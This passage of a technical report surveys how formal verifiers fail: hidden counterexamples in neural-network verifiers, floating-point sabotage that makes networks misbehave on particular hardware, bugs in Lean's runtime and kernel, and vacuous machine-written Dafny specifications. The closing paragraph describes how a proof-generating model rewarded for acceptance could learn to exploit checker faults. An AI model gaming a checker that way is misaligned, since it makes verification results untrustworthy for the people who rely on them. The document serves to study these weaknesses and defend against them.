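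In such tasks, a verifier must determine whether a network gives the same label to every input within a small distance of a given one. Zhou and colleagues created tasks with known answers by training networks to contain hidden counterexamples. For each of ten inputs per network, they picked a random point near the edge of the permitted region and a wrong label for it. One part of the training loss pushes the network to give that point the wrong label, but only by a small margin, because a large margin makes the point easier to find. The other part trains the network to correctly label any inputs that an automated attack finds in the same region. Training on only the newest attack left no counterexample hidden, so they used the attacks from up to 300 recent rounds.

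They then searched each region with stronger attacks, one of which used 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the counterexamples that none of these attacks found. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks. A verifier that reports a proof for any of these cases is wrong.

The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly approved 29 cases. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each in the worse of two settings, wrongly approved the same ten cases. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, but neither could run on the networks that accounted for 19 of the 2023 version's 29 errors.

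The errors seem to have two sources. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share a library, auto_LiRPA, which mishandled layers that average the values in a small window as it moves across an image. Its code for these layers worked only when the window moved by its own width, and otherwise gave wrong results without warning. Marabou's developers suspect that its errors come from its connection to Gurobi, an external solver, but the exact cause remains unknown.

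The test can miss smaller faults. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke two of the verifiers by making them consider narrower ranges of values than the network can produce. On four of the networks, they had to shrink the ranges by at least 26 percent before either verifier approved any hidden counterexample. This is probably because these networks are hard to verify, so a slightly faulty tool still runs out of time before it reaches a wrong proof.

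### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounding

A verifier without such bugs can still prove something untrue of the running program. Most neural network verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, computed from left to right, gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. The order of operations also matters, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both.

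In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) sabotaged a network that recognises handwritten digits. They added a neuron that computes a sum whose rounded result depends on the machine and its settings, and that changes the network's labels when the result indicates a particular machine or setting. One version classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor, classified 0.11 percent correctly when it processed one image at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed ten together, because the batch size changed the order of additions.

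The researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration missed the sabotage that depends on precision and the hardest version of the sabotage that depends on the order of operations. None of the eight computing environments in the experiment triggered that hardest version, so the risk from it is still theoretical. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verifier would then check a different function from the one the deployed program computes. The verifier has to follow the deployed program's precision, rounding and order of operations, which is practical only if these never change.

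Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give a rough indication of how often rounding matters by accident, which sabotaged networks don't show. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, they translated networks from earlier competitions into C and reran the known counterexamples. In two of 208 tasks, none of the counterexamples still worked.

They also give a one-line example, the function x / (1 + |x|), which never decreases as x grows if x is a real number. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. In the second case, adding 1 makes the denominator larger than 16, where 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart as they are near 15. The denominator is therefore rounded up too far, and the quotient comes out too small.

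Verifiers for ordinary C code model rounding, but they struggle with neural networks. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them, including UAutomizer, on 912 programs ranging from single functions to whole networks. On average, a tool gave the correct verdict for 11 percent of the programs and an incorrect one for 3 percent, so about one in five of its definite answers was wrong, counting both false proofs and false alarms. Neural ranking functions mostly avoid the rounding problem because the solver checks them as formulas and they don't have to be run afterward.

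### A verified library on an unverified runtime

Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker, so people can write a program in it and prove theorems about the same code. Ten AI agents used Lean to build lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and to prove it correct. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which Claude attacked the code with its theorems removed. Claude ran the code about 106 million times on generated inputs over roughly 19 hours.

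Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere. One was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. Nobody had proved any theorems about this parser. The header of a 156-byte file can list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program crashes when it tries to reserve that much memory.

The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes and computes this sum with 64-bit integers. For n = 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but allows far more data to be written there, which can overwrite other memory. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 released until then.

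Neither fault contradicts what the agents had proved. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte, at any compression level, returns the original. It is about the functions as Lean defines them. It does not cover how the compiled program manages memory, how it reads archives, or what the decompressor does with a file that lean-zip's own compressor did not produce. The theorem would also be true of two functions that return their input unchanged, so the library needs separate proofs about the compression format.

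The result still supports verification, because the testing found nothing wrong in the verified part. The post compares this result to a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified compiler, in which Yang and colleagues found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation steps.

### Correct proofs of empty or weak specifications

Any verifier should accept the running example once its assertion is deleted, because there is nothing left to violate. This happens in practice when models write the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined a published method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, for translation into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for the HumanEval problems. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition,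 which is a statement of what must be true when a function returns. Only 1.9 percent had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the specification.

For most of these programs, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but not that the output was correct. The method's prompt encourages this, because its example has no postcondition and lists expected outputs that Dafny assumes instead of proving. Vempaty and colleagues also caution that a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition, so 1.9 percent is not the share of meaningful proofs. Although 92.6 percent of all samples passed the standard tests, the verifier's approval contributed little evidence that the programs worked.

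The paper's system rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.5 percent) failed hidden tests on one problem set, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) failed on another. Weak specifications are one likely cause, but errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also produce such failures. In the paper's example of a weak specification, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a result of at least 0. A function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore passes.

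People make these mistakes too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI agents audit CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems with human-written Lean specifications. The audit found errors in 80 of the specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 48 of the 80, the mistake was in expressing the requirement in Lean. The most common slip was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element" becomes "the list is not empty and the result is its largest element", which no program can satisfy for an empty list.

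Trying to prove a program correct exposed only about half of the bad specifications. The agents found programs that provably met 34, 33 and 24 of them, and did so more often when the error made the specification weaker. CLEVER also requires a proof that a model's specification is equivalent to the reference one. But two specifications that no program can meet are automatically equivalent, and Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

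Software can catch some of these mistakes. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, such as x < 0 and x > 0, every conclusion becomes provable. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a tool that tries to prove such contradictions. A tool can also detect weak postconditions by testing whether they reject outputs known to be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues applied this check and others to 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests, and only 41 percent passed every check. These checks still miss any requirement that no test exercises, so someone who knows what the program is for has to read the specification.

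### Repairing a checker and retraining a network

Hand-written checkers also make mistakes. They differ from a trained network that is rarely wrong mainly in what happens after someone finds an error. After Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases, the developers of auto_LiRPA could trace the wrong proofs to one assumption about averaging layers. Correcting it fixed that fault for every network, including ones nobody had tested. Users could also tell which earlier results to doubt, namely those about networks where the averaging window does not move by its own width.

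When a network wrongly approves a program, developers can add that program to the training data. The retrained network may then reject it and many similar programs, but no one can say exactly which programs the fix covers. Retraining also changes weights that the network uses for other programs, so it can introduce new errors.

This difference is smaller for large verifiers. Marabou's developers never identified the exact cause of its wrong proofs. Manino and colleagues tested versions of the C verifier ESBMC from 2018 onwards and found that newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones. New features bring new faults. *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver*, by TBTL, traces one in a specialised part of the SMT solver cvc5 to a misplaced overflow check. Until developers find such a fault, users of a large verifier, much like users of a network, can judge it only by its past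 answers. The exception is a verifier that backs each answer with evidence a smaller program can check, as the AI-written SAT solvers do.

### Small kernels and second checkers

Lean uses this design. Its automated provers can be as complicated as their developers like, because every proof has to pass a check by a comparatively small program called the kernel. For example, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists a bug that made one automated prover produce proofs the kernel rejected. Some users' proofs failed, but the bug did not produce a false theorem.

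*Lean4Lean* notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel in the whole release history of Lean 3. But in July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. It exploited a missing check in the kernel, and Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of "false", a statement from which every other statement follows. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account that they pushed a fix an hour after the report. By mid-September, OpenAI's internal models had found three more ways to prove "false".

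Lean has independent checkers that can test the same proofs, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. They protect against some of these faults.

| Fault in Lean's official checker | nanoda | lean4lean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing check on certain nested data types | Not affected | Affected |
| Answers depended on the order of earlier queries | Not affected | Not reported |
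| Accepted certain terms it should have rejected | Affected | Believed unaffected |
| Overflow of a 32-bit counter in the runtime | Not affected | Not reported |

A second checker helps only where its faults differ from the first's. lean4lean shared the July fault because its developers had copied that part of the official kernel's design, much as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared a library. Even checkers with different faults may not be enough, since one proof can exploit a fault in each. Kumar's false proof also passed a version of nanoda that was a week out of date, because it used a separate bug there. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore advises people who check proofs from untrusted sources to update both checkers.

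All four faults require a deliberately constructed input, so someone writing a proof in good faith is very unlikely to trigger them. Guess-and-check is riskier because the proofs come from a model that may have been trained to get them accepted. If the checker has a fault, a long enough search can find it, and training can then reward the model for using it.
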